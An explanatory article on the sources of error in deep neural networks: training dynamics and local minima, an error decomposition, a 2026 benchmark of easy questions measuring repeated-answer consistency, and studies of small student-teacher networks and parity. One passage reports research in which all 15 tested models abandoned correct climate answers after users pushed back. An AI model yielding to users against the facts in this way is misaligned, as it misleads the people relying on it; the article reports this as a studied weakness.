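# Why deep neural networks make errors, and whether the errors can be eliminated

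## How neural networks learn and what counts as an error

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. A deep network does this in many layers, each of which works on the results of the layer before. Programmers choose the form of the function, and a training procedure sets the weights from examples, so nobody writes down the rules for telling a taxi from a dog.

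These networks recognise faces, write software and prove theorems. They also make errors. An error, or failure, is an output that differs from the correct one for that input. Some errors look bizarre. Around 2018, Communications of the ACM reported a finding from Kyushu University that changing one pixel of an image could change a network's answer from taxi to dog. Even the leading language models of 2026 get some questions wrong that people find easy.

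Some networks learn only part of a task, which is an incomplete solution. Others get a task right almost every time but fail on an input that looks no harder than similar inputs, which is an occasional error. Training sometimes gets stuck at weights that are better than those nearby but not the best possible. This is a common explanation for both problems, but it is one of several possible ones.

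### Training with two weights

Take a network with two weights, a and b, and give it the task of returning whatever number x it receives. The network multiplies x by a, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies by b:

output = b · max(0, a·x)

Suppose the training data is a single example, with input 1 and correct output 1. Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data and that training is meant to reduce. Here we can use the squared difference between the correct output and the network's output, so loss = (1 − b · max(0, a))².

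Gradient descent lowers the loss by many small changes to the weights. At each step the computer works out the slope of the loss in each weight and moves the weights downhill:

new weight = old weight − η · slope

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1 and starting values a = 0.5 and b = 1, the output is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. The slopes are −1 for a and −0.5 for b, so the step takes a to 0.6 and b to 1.05, and the loss falls to 0.137. The next step lowers it to 0.067. Further steps push the product of a and b towards 1, where the loss is zero. The loss can't go any lower, so every pair of values whose product is 1 is a global optimum, including a = b = 1 and a = 2 with b = 0.5. Large networks also have many equally good settings of their weights, and Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, concludes that training does not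 recover a unique "true" set.

If training starts instead from a = −0.5 and b = 1, the network multiplies 1 by a negative number, replaces the result with zero, and outputs zero. The loss is 1, and it stays 1 if either weight changes a little. Both slopes are therefore zero, and gradient descent never changes the weights. A setting that no small change improves is called a local optimum (or local minimum). This one is bad because other settings give a lower loss.

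The slopes are also zero at a = b = 0, but this is a saddle point because raising both weights together lowers the loss, while raising a and lowering b increases it. Gradient descent does escape if it starts nearby, at a = b = 0.01, but its first step lowers the loss by less than one ten-thousandth. Someone watching only the loss could easily mistake a slow escape from a saddle point for being permanently stuck.

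Real networks can have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and their loss is an average over an enormous number of examples. Computing the exact slope at every step would take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is right on average. Aboulalaâ notes that the procedure is not guaranteed to reach a global optimum.

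The starting weights also affect how well a network learns. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, cite an experiment in which a network learned a classification task with one method of choosing random starting weights but failed to converge with another. In a second experiment, the choice of method changed the test error by up to 12%, and they take this as a sign that the runs ended in quite different minima. How often large networks encounter bad local optima is a separate question, with proofs on both sides for particular kinds of network.

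### Language models

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Its layers then update each vector using the others, through an operation called attention. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes how a layer uses each token's vector to compute a query (the information sought for that token), a key (the kind of information available from it) and a value (the information itself). The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more the second token's value contributes to the first token's update. In the notation of *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), the match between token i's query qᵢ and token j's key kⱼ is sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the number of entries in each key vector. A function called softmax then turns the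 matches into positive weights that add up to 1.

The network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program draws one token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more even or more unequal. If implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at every step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one, so most systems exclude the least probable tokens before drawing. Some of a language model's errors therefore result from an unlucky draw, and a second run may well give the right answer. Other errors occur because the wrong answer has the highest probability.

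Written-out reasoning, or chain of thought, lets a network do longer calculations. A single pass runs through a fixed number of layers, which limits how long a calculation it can do, but intermediate tokens carry results from one pass to the next. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers that can use such tokens are strictly more powerful than those that cannot. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves a converse, that on suitably serial tasks, replacing the chain with filler text drops accuracy to chance, no matter how the network was trained.

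With more steps, chance can also affect the answer more. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) put each question to models from 2025 at least 30 times and split the error into bias, the part that repeats from run to run, and variance, the part that varies. Variance made up a larger share of the error when the reasoning was longer. This pattern remained when they compared longer and shorter answers to the same question, so it was not due only to hard questions drawing longer reasoning.

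### Where error comes in

The two-weight network can go wrong in most of the ways that a large one can. If the recorded answer for input 1 were sometimes 0.9 and sometimes 1.1, no network could be right every time, because the noise is in the task. If the task included negative numbers, the network could not represent the solution, because no choice of a and b returns both 1 for 1 and −1 for −1. The single training example fits "return the number" and "square the number" equally well, and only more data could distinguish between them. If training ends after two steps, the network outputs 0.74 instead of 1.

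Learning theory adds these four causes up. Let R stand for the expected loss on fresh inputs from the training distribution, the mix of inputs that training drew on. Compare four predictors: the best of any kind (f\*), the best that this network could be with any weights (g), the one with the lowest loss on the training examples (h), and the one that training delivers (t). Then

R(t) = R(f\*) + [R(g) − R(f\*)] + [R(h) − R(g)] + [R(t) − R(h)]

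The terms are the irreducible error (also called the Bayes risk), the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. The equation itself is trivial, since everything in the middle cancels. Its use is that each term responds to a different remedy. Here is a split of a 5% error rate, with numbers invented for illustration:

| Predictor | Error rate | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
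| Best possible predictor of any kind | 1.0% | 1.0 points, irreducible |
| This network with the best possible weights | 1.5% | 0.5 points, approximation |
| Weights with the lowest training loss | 3.5% | 2.0 points, estimation |
| Weights that training reached | 5.0% | 1.5 points, optimisation |

In this example, escaping every bad local optimum would only lower the error rate from 5% to 3.5%. More training examples would reduce the 2 points of estimation error. A larger network would reduce the half point of approximation error, though in the classical account it also raises the estimation error. The last 1% would remain unless the task changed, for instance if the inputs carried more information.

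In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet added the optimisation term to the older split in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. Of the methods they compared, the stochastic ones were the worst at minimising the training loss but gave the best results on new data for a given computing time, because their steps are quick and leave time for more examples. Stopping short of the optimum can therefore be better when computing time is limited. Their analysis assumed a loss surface with a single minimum, however, so it does not cover bad local optima. Much later theory avoids the problem by assuming that the optimisation error is zero. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large families of such results, and the complete analyses it presents, with all three terms, need a specially structured network. For a large network in practical use, nobody knows the values in the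 middle rows of the table.

*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) cautions that this split is similar to the one between bias and variance but not the same. Hägele and colleagues depart further from the bias-variance split because they hold one trained network fixed and vary only its inputs and random draws.

Two causes of error lie outside the sum. The first is that inputs in use may not come from the training distribution, as the sum requires. With a = b = 1, the network is perfect on the training example but returns 0 for an input of −1, and no amount of training on positive numbers would have exposed the fault. The second is that the loss often cannot measure what people want. The most natural loss for a classifier is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent needs a smoother substitute. The mismatch is more fundamental for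 language models. Their basic training rewards a high probability for whatever token came next in the training text, and high probability, in Aboulalaâ's words, means "typical, not correct". Later training on human preferences has a bias towards agreeing with the user, according to Barolo.

### Opacity

With two weights, anyone can find the cause of a failure: a is negative, so the output is zero. Nobody can do this with billions of weights, even though every weight can be inspected. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that a trained network is fully transparent as mathematics, but the formula can't be intelligibly interpreted in terms of the thing it is about. The training procedure is also well understood, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) observes that students in a first course often program it themselves. Opacity is a fact about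 what people know, and *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, adds that it varies from person to person, so what is opaque to a user may be clear to an engineer.

The word can mean that people cannot read from the weights how the network computes its output, that they cannot explain a given error after it has happened, or that they cannot predict the next one.

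Researchers have recovered the rules that some small networks follow, so *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) goes too far in claiming that reading a deep network's weights can never reveal its rules. Explaining an error can be easier than reading the weights. For example, language models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry", and Barolo explains, without using the weights, that the network received the word as a few tokens rather than as individual letters.

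Errors can also be partly predictable. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) gave three language models about 200,000 prompts with long repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list. They supposed that small inaccuracies in attention accumulate as the task gets longer, until the total crosses a threshold and the model outputs a wrong token. From this they derived a formula for accuracy with two adjustable parameters, roughly a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong answers. It fitted most of the eight tasks well and failed completely on one. A simpler formula, which assumes that each token goes wrong independently with probability r and so gives an accuracy of (1 − r)ⁿ for n tokens, fitted poorly. The successful formula predicts what share of lists of a given length will come out wrong, but not which ones.

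### What "no errors" can mean

A network can pass a test without errors and still make errors on other inputs. Suppose it answers 1,000 randomly chosen inputs correctly. If its true error rate were 0.3%, it would still get all 1,000 right about one time in twenty. The result therefore makes error rates above roughly 0.3% unlikely, but lower rates remain possible. This conclusion applies only to inputs from the same mix as the test.

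Here, errors count as eliminated if the network makes none on a stated set of inputs. The two-weight network with a = b = 1 returns max(0, x), which equals the target, x, for every x ≥ 0. This argument covers infinitely many inputs, which no test could do. It does not cover x = −1, where the network returns 0 instead of −1, so a claim that errors have been eliminated must state the set of inputs.

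Errors are bounded when a proof or statistical argument shows that their rate or size is below a stated limit. The test of 1,000 inputs, which found no errors, bounds the error rate at about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If training stops when the product of a and b is 0.99, the network is slightly wrong on every positive number, but the size of its error is at most 0.01 for inputs between 0 and 1.

An error is managed when it still occurs but is stopped before it does harm. A second program may catch it, a majority vote across several runs may override it, or the system may abstain, which means declining to answer when confidence is too low. Voting helps only with errors that vary from run to run, so it cannot correct a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

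## Leading language models on questions that people find easy

Language models that have helped to settle famous problems in mathematics still get some simple questions wrong. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) reveal little about these errors because they use hard questions and check whether a model can answer them, not whether it always does. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked models easy questions repeatedly. Google DeepMind released their benchmark on 24 November 2026.

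One of the questions shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Others use only text, and ask the model to reverse a string, sort a list or follow an instruction about the form of its answer. Most need no outside knowledge, so guessing at unknown facts, a separate source of error, causes few of the mistakes.

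### Choosing the questions

Kelly and colleagues started from silly errors that people had posted on social media, and drew up a list of 23 basic skills. They then wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a strong model to get wrong. Five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI answered each question four times, and the researchers kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. This left 321 questions, which they called seeds.

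The researchers wrote four near-copies of each seed, changing the names, the order of the clauses or the look of the picture while keeping the task the same. Each near-copy also had to cause at least one error, this time in a panel of seven models. They dropped six seeds because they could not find four near-copies that met this requirement.

Four people then answered each of the 315 remaining seeds with pen and paper, without a calculator, web search or AI. The researchers discarded 64 families (a seed with its near-copies) because fewer than three of the four people solved the seed. They discarded 115 of the remaining 251 after an audit found ambiguous wording or pictures, wrong reference answers, or near-copies that changed the task. Simple questions with a single clear answer are evidently hard to write. Finally, they cut one near-copy from each family, which left 136 families of four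 prompts, or 544 prompts, 316 of which include an image. The researchers published 112 prompts and kept the rest private so that the answers would not end up in training data.

### Counting repeated successes

Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times, without tools such as web search or code execution. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the answers with the reference answers.

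If c of a model's n answers to a prompt are correct, its ordinary accuracy is c/n. Two further measures describe what happens if someone draws k of the n answers at random:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k answers is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all of them are. If a model gets a prompt right in five runs out of six, its accuracy is 83%. Any four of its answers include a correct one, so its pass@4 is 100%. But only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain only correct answers, so its pass^4 is 33%.

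The family pass^4 is the chance that sixteen answers, four to each of the four prompts in a family, are all correct. It is calculated by multiplying the four prompts' pass^4 values. The family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the sixteen answers is correct.

Small error rates compound over sixteen answers. If a model is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting sixteen in a row right is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. At 95% per answer, the chance is 44%.

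Errors that always occur on the same prompt compound much less. Suppose a model gets 99 of 100 prompts right every time and the last one wrong every time. Its accuracy is again 99%. The 100 prompts make 25 families, and the model always gets every prompt right in 24 of them, so its average family pass^4 is 96%.

### The scores

The five best models gave a correct answer on 96% to 98% of single tries. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. These are the figures for six of the models, each at its highest tested level of reasoning effort:

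| Model | A single answer is correct | At least one of four is correct | All four are correct | All sixteen in a family are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
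| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind over sixteen tries. Safety filters account for a few of those points, because they blocked 1.6% of Opus 5.5's answers and the benchmark counts a blocked answer as a failure. But across all 18 models, 95% of the 5,823 failures were wrong answers.

The order of the top three models is less certain than it appears in the table. The margins of error in the last column are about 4 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5 or 6 for the next two models, so their ranges overlap. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reported the three models still in the same order on 4 December.

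On average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from prompts that it got right in some runs and wrong in others. The split varies greatly between models. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the second and third columns of numbers are almost equal, so its answers hardly varied between runs. The published averages imply that it gave 73 wrong answers, 66 of them on eleven prompts that it failed every time. This concentration of errors also explains why it did so well over sixteen answers. If its errors had been independent, an accuracy of 97.8% would have given a family pass^4 of only about 70%.

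For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the same two columns differ by 31 points. Taking a majority vote over several runs could correct many of its errors, but would correct almost none of GPT-6.2 Astra's.

### What kinds of error remain

Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 as a judge to sort the wrong answers by cause. For each prompt that a model failed, the judge read one of the wrong answers along with the question and the reference answer. It attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Images appear in 58% of the prompts, so prompts with images account for a disproportionate share of the errors. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84% of cases. No human annotators checked the labels, and both judges were among the models tested, so the percentages are approximate.

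In 40% of the failed cases the answer was nearly right, either off by one or with a single wrong element. In 16% the error involved an object partly hidden or overlapped by another, such as a key in a bunch on a ring.

About 8% of the wrong answers fitted a more familiar question than the one in the prompt. For example, a model given a well-known riddle with one crucial detail changed might give the answer to the original riddle. One would expect this from a network whose basic training rewards the typical continuation of a text.

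The judge also found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while following a simple procedure on text, and 111 of these came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result step by step but then gave a different final answer.

Extra reasoning helped much more with text than with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues moved Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. The average gain across the 18 models was 28.5 points on tasks that put strict constraints on the answer and 1.9 points on counting objects. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored lower on vision at its highest setting than at its lowest, though some of that difference may be chance because there were only 51 families of vision tasks.

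A likely reason is that writing out steps helps with longer calculations, such as sorting a list, but not with recognizing what is in a picture. If the network's internal representation of the picture has merged two overlapping keys into one, writing more text can't separate them.

Higher effort also made answers more consistent. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the gap between the share of questions it got right at least once in four tries and the share it got right all four times shrank from 11.2 points to 3.2. Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with a larger share of error from variance. The two results may be compatible, because Hägele and colleagues compared the longer and shorter answers that a model happened to give, while Kelly and colleagues changed the effort setting.

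### Why one prompt fails and its near-copy does not

For the twelve best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed only one of the four prompts and got the other three right in all six runs. A model that lacked a skill the family needs, such as counting partly hidden objects, would be expected to fail all four. If failures on different prompts were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 would have been 77.4%. It was 80.5%, so failing one prompt made failing its near-copies only slightly more likely.

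Different models tended to fail the same prompt, so chance alone does not explain the failures either. In families that at least three models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had landed on a prompt at random. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same near-copy. Of the 108 answers to that prompt, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three prompts combined.

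Many of these errors seem to depend on details that people barely notice, and on weaknesses that models from different companies share. The shared weaknesses are some evidence against bad local optima as the main cause. The companies train their models separately, from different random starting weights, so there is no obvious reason why several runs should get stuck in ways that make the same prompt fail. Similar training data, network designs and training goals are more natural explanations. However, the evidence is indirect, because it consists only of the models' answers, and nobody has traced these errors to the weights.

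A mistake in the reference answer would also make many models appear to fail the same prompt. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 check the answers marked wrong, and it flagged 3% as possibly correct or defensible. That is about 170 answers, less than the total the 18 models gave to two prompts. Such mistakes could explain an occasional case but not the general pattern.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail easy tasks for lack of capability. Their main evidence is that the twelve best models have a family pass@4 between 99.3% and 100%. But this measure is very lenient, as it requires only one correct answer in sixteen, to any of four different prompts. Random guessing between four options would achieve this 99% of the time. The eleven prompts that GPT-6.2 Astra always fails also look more like a narrow inability than an ability that it uses inconsistently. It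 usually solves the near-copies of these prompts, so it has the general skill, but something about the prompts themselves makes it fail.

### How easy the questions are

People made errors on these questions too. They answered correctly 90.8% of the time on the 136 seeds in the final benchmark, less often than the leading models. This figure overstates people's accuracy, because the researchers had kept only the seeds that at least three of four people solved. On all 315 candidate seeds, people were correct 80.3% of the time. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to the person rather than the question. For instance, three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

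There is no human score for family pass^4, because nobody had people answer sixteen times per family. If people's errors were independent, an accuracy of 90.8% would give a score of about 21%. The true score is probably higher, because people would also repeat some of their errors on the same questions, but nothing in the benchmark suggests that it would be 100%.

Still, these human slips do not explain the models' failures. When Kelly and colleagues looked only at the 86 families whose seed all four people had solved, the models did no better. People and models also had trouble with different tasks. People were most accurate on vision (84% of the candidate seeds) and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%). Models had the reverse order, with 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks. Over 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human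 and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but models almost always solved it.

### From the benchmark to everyday use

The benchmark's error rates don't apply to everyday questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that some model had already failed. When they cut the last near-copy from each family, they also usually cut the one that models passed most often. The bias is smaller for the 16 of the 18 models that came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, but it remains, because a newer model is more likely to fail a prompt that an older model failed than an average prompt. To work out an everyday error rate, one would need to know how many easy questions the researchers rejected because every model got them right.

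Rojas writes that the best model still gets about one in thirteen easy questions wrong, and applies this rate to people checking a tax calculation. The rate comes from GPT-6.2 Astra, which fell 7.6% short of a perfect score over sixteen answers to four prompts. On a single try, it was wrong about once in 45, even on questions chosen to be troublesome.

Everyday use also differs from the benchmark in other ways. A model that can run code might avoid many errors in counting letters or sorting lists. But everyday tasks often take many steps, and one early error can make the later steps wrong. Most of the benchmark's images came from an image generator, and photographs may be easier or harder.

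Newer models make far fewer errors on this set of questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is from the generation before GPT-6 and was not on the panels used to select the prompts, had a family pass^4 of 54.2%, compared with 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The scores do not show which changes in training or design removed the errors. Google DeepMind is offering $50,000 in prizes for new tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

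Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. But Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so it is unclear whether a user could rely on hedging to spot an error.

### Other tests of consistency

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested chatbots on questions closer to those people ask in practice. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and checked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. The most common problems included giving outdated figures and presenting rules for one part of the UK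 as if they applied everywhere. Models were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

A test over ten weeks isolates the effect of random draws less well than six runs of a fixed model, because the company may change the model during the test and the correct answer may change too. But the ten-week test is closer to what a user who returns to the same chatbot would see.

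The Open Data Institute tested models on questions about British government services and reported extremely high variance in every model. The form of the prompt mattered here too, since giving the models example answers to follow made them less accurate.

Language models can also change their answers because a user objects. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports that, in research backed by UNESCO and University College London, all 15 models tested gave up correct answers about the climate after users pushed back. This fits the bias towards agreeing with the user that training on human preferences can create. Asking the original question many times would not reveal this weakness.

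Consistency may also be improving more slowly than accuracy. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues on AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. On several benchmarks, the agents' accuracy had risen faster than their consistency from run to run or their resistance to small changes in the task.

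## Small networks that get stuck in training, and the parity function

Researchers have only indirect evidence against bad local optima in leading language models, but they can test for them directly in small networks. They choose a task that the network could do perfectly with the right weights, and check whether training finds those weights. Some small networks end up in bad local optima, and making them slightly larger usually helps. On other tasks, training fails for a different reason, and larger networks fail too.

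### The old fear of bad minima

Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights, so it cannot detect better weights elsewhere. In 1992 Blum and Rivest proved that training even a very simple network is NP-hard, so as far as anyone knows, no method can do it quickly for every set of training data. Kawaguchi (2016) writes in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that such worries helped shrink the field, as many researchers turned to methods whose loss has no bad minima.

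After deep networks had started to work well, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that the main obstacle to training was saddle points. A point where every slope is zero is a minimum if the loss curves up in every direction, and a saddle point if it curves up in some directions and down in others. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, such a point would be a minimum one time in four with two weights, and less than once in 10³⁰ with 100 weights. Physicists had analyzed random functions of many variables more carefully and found that nearly all the minima are almost as low as the lowest one, and that the higher points of zero slope are saddles.

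A neural network's loss is not a random function, so Dauphin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small networks trained on shrunken pictures of digits and objects. They found that points with higher error had more downward directions. They also pointed out that plateaus, where the loss is almost flat, often surround saddle points and can greatly slow training.

Researchers later proved results for a simplified kind of network called a deep linear network, which leaves out the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without that operation, the two-weight network from the first section has output = b·a·x and loss = (1 − ab)². The original network was stuck at a = −0.5 and b = 1, but from the same point, one training step now lowers the loss from 2.25 to 1.37, and a becomes positive on the third step. The only point where the slopes are zero but the loss is not is the saddle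 point at a = b = 0.

Kawaguchi proved that in linear networks of any depth and width, given the squared loss and mild conditions on the training data, every local minimum is a global one and every other point of zero slope is a saddle. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result on minima to other smooth, bowl-shaped loss functions, under different conditions.

Kawaguchi also found that saddles can get worse with depth. In the example, the slopes are about −0.02 when both weights are 0.01. Adding a third layer makes the output a·b·c·x, and the slopes are then about −0.0002 when all three weights are 0.01. At the three-weight saddle, the loss has no downward curvature and falls only when all three weights change together.

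A deep linear network can only compute linear functions, however many layers it has, so the proofs leave out most of what makes neural networks useful. Kawaguchi extended them to networks with the max(0, ·) step by assuming that whether a unit outputs zero is independent of the input, which isn't true of real networks.

### Minima that do trap networks

*Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks* (Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu, 2016) gives counterexamples small enough to check by hand. One uses a network with a single unit, whose output is v·max(0, w·x + b) + c, and five training points: (5, 2), (4, 1), (3, 0), (1, −3) and (−1, 3). At w = 1, b = −3, v = 1 and c = 0, the network fits the first three points exactly. It outputs 0 for the other two and misses each by 3, so the loss is 9 + 9 = 18.

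No small change to the parameters lowers this loss. The unit outputs zero at the last two points, so only c affects the network's output there, and moving c towards one target moves it away from the other. But with w = −7, b = −4, and v and c unchanged, the network fits the point (−1, 3), outputs 0 at every other point, and has a loss of only 14.

An example like this proves that bad minima exist, but not that training often ends in them. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) studies how often it does by training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher's weights are fixed, and its outputs count as the correct answers. If both networks have the same number of units, a student with the teacher's weights would make no errors.

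Safran and Shamir proved that bad minima exist in this setting for every size from 6 to 20 units. They ran gradient descent until the slope of the loss was almost zero, then used arithmetic with guaranteed precision to show that the loss there was well above zero and curved upwards in every direction. This let them prove that a true local minimum lay nearby, within about two millionths in every case they checked. With fewer than 6 units, gradient descent always seemed to find the best solution.

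### A student that copies a teacher

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, worked out what these minima look like. Both networks add up the outputs of their units:

output = max(0, w₁·x) + max(0, w₂·x) + … + max(0, w_K·x)

Here x is a list of random numbers, and each w is a unit's list of weights, which can be pictured as an arrow. The teacher's arrows are at right angles to one another. The loss is the squared difference between the two outputs, averaged over all possible inputs rather than over a training set.

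In this set-up, any loss that remains after training is optimisation error, because the other sources of error in the first section's sum are absent. The answers contain no noise, the student can represent the solution, and there is no training sample that could introduce error.

The loss depends only on the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them, so Huang and colleagues derived equations for how these change during training and solved them from 10,000 random starts for each size. The equations give the average behaviour of training runs on very long inputs, which replaces thousands of separate runs. Simulations with inputs of 196 to 784 numbers showed the same structure with more scatter.

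The student's chance of success fell steeply as the networks grew, even though a perfect solution always existed:

| Units in the teacher | Success with an equal number of units | Success with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.1% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 66.4% | 97.3% |
| 12 | 45.1% | 91.4% |
| 15 | 21.8% | 75.4% |
| 17 | 13.2% | 57.5% |
| 19 | 7.4% | 44.2% |

Failed runs ended at a few distinct loss levels. Each level corresponded to a particular number of student units whose weight vectors pointed roughly opposite to the teacher's.

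One might expect gradient descent to turn these units round. The reason it does not lies in a simple identity:

max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z

Reversing a unit therefore changes the network's output by exactly z, a linear function of the input. The other units can partly compensate by each tilting slightly towards the missing direction, and the slopes then cancel. Turning the reversed unit back would help only if the other units also undid their adjustments, and no small step in that direction lowers the loss.

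In another set of 10,000 runs with a 17-unit teacher, Huang and colleagues counted the reversed units at the end of training:

| Reversed units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the best solution) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

The columns do not add up to 100% because some runs ended in other states. With two extra units, almost every run succeeded. However, in the paper's comparison of training methods, plain gradient descent succeeded in only 77.5% of runs with the same 17 and 19 units, and in 99.5% if the student also trained the weights on its units' outputs. Safran and Shamir's results fit the higher figure better. They ran plain gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of sizes up to 20, and never found a bad minimum when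 the student had at least two extra units.

### Why extra units help

A wider network can contain a stuck narrower one. Suppose that a unit with output weight v splits into two identical units with output weights λv and (1 − λ)v. The network still computes the same function, its loss is the same, and all its slopes are still zero. But the two copies can now move apart. If one moves by (1 − λ)δ and the other by −λδ, their direct effects on the output cancel, and what remains is a change in the loss proportional to

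λ(1 − λ) · q(δ)

where q(δ) measures how the loss responds to bending that unit's contribution in the direction δ. The factor λ(1 − λ) is positive when λ is between 0 and 1 and negative otherwise. So unless q is zero in every direction, some way of splitting the unit opens a path downhill.

Ding, Li and Sun (2026) extended this to a full classification for networks with smooth units in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*. Splitting a unit at a local minimum usually produces either a mixture of minima and saddles or only saddles. Splitting one at a saddle always produces saddles. Widening a network can therefore create a path of descent from a bad minimum, but it cannot turn a saddle into a minimum.

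Huang and colleagues saw the same effect when they gave stuck students small random pushes. A student as wide as the teacher returned to where it had been, while one with an extra unit moved away. No student with an extra unit ended with exactly one reversed unit, but combinations of two or more reversed units could still trap such students.

Extra width does not always remove the traps. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, constructed a teacher with two inputs and three units for which bad minima exist however wide the student is. If both networks also have a skip connection, which is a direct linear link from input to output, the student can correct the linear error of a reversed unit without tilting the others. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that no bad minima then remain if the student is at least as wide as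 the teacher, the teacher's arrows lie in one plane, and no unit has a negative output weight. They found the proofs with substantial help from AI and checked them in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

### The parity function

The parity of a group of bits is odd if the group contains an odd number of ones, and even otherwise. It is trivial to compute, but it has an unusual property that shows up with only three bits:

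| First two bits | Third bit is 0 | Third bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | even | odd |
| 0, 1 | odd | even |
| 1, 0 | odd | even |
| 1, 1 | even | odd |

Every row contains one "odd" and one "even", so someone who knows only the first two bits can do no better than guess. The same is true of any other pair, and of any single bit. In most tasks, part of the input gives a clue to the answer, and a network can start from that clue and improve. A network learning parity has no such starting point, because the relevant bits give no clue until all of them are included.

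With only two bits, the difficulty of learning parity looks similar to that of training a student network to match a teacher network. When Świrszcz and colleagues trained small networks on two-bit parity, gradient descent succeeded in 23% of runs with two units and in 89% with seven.

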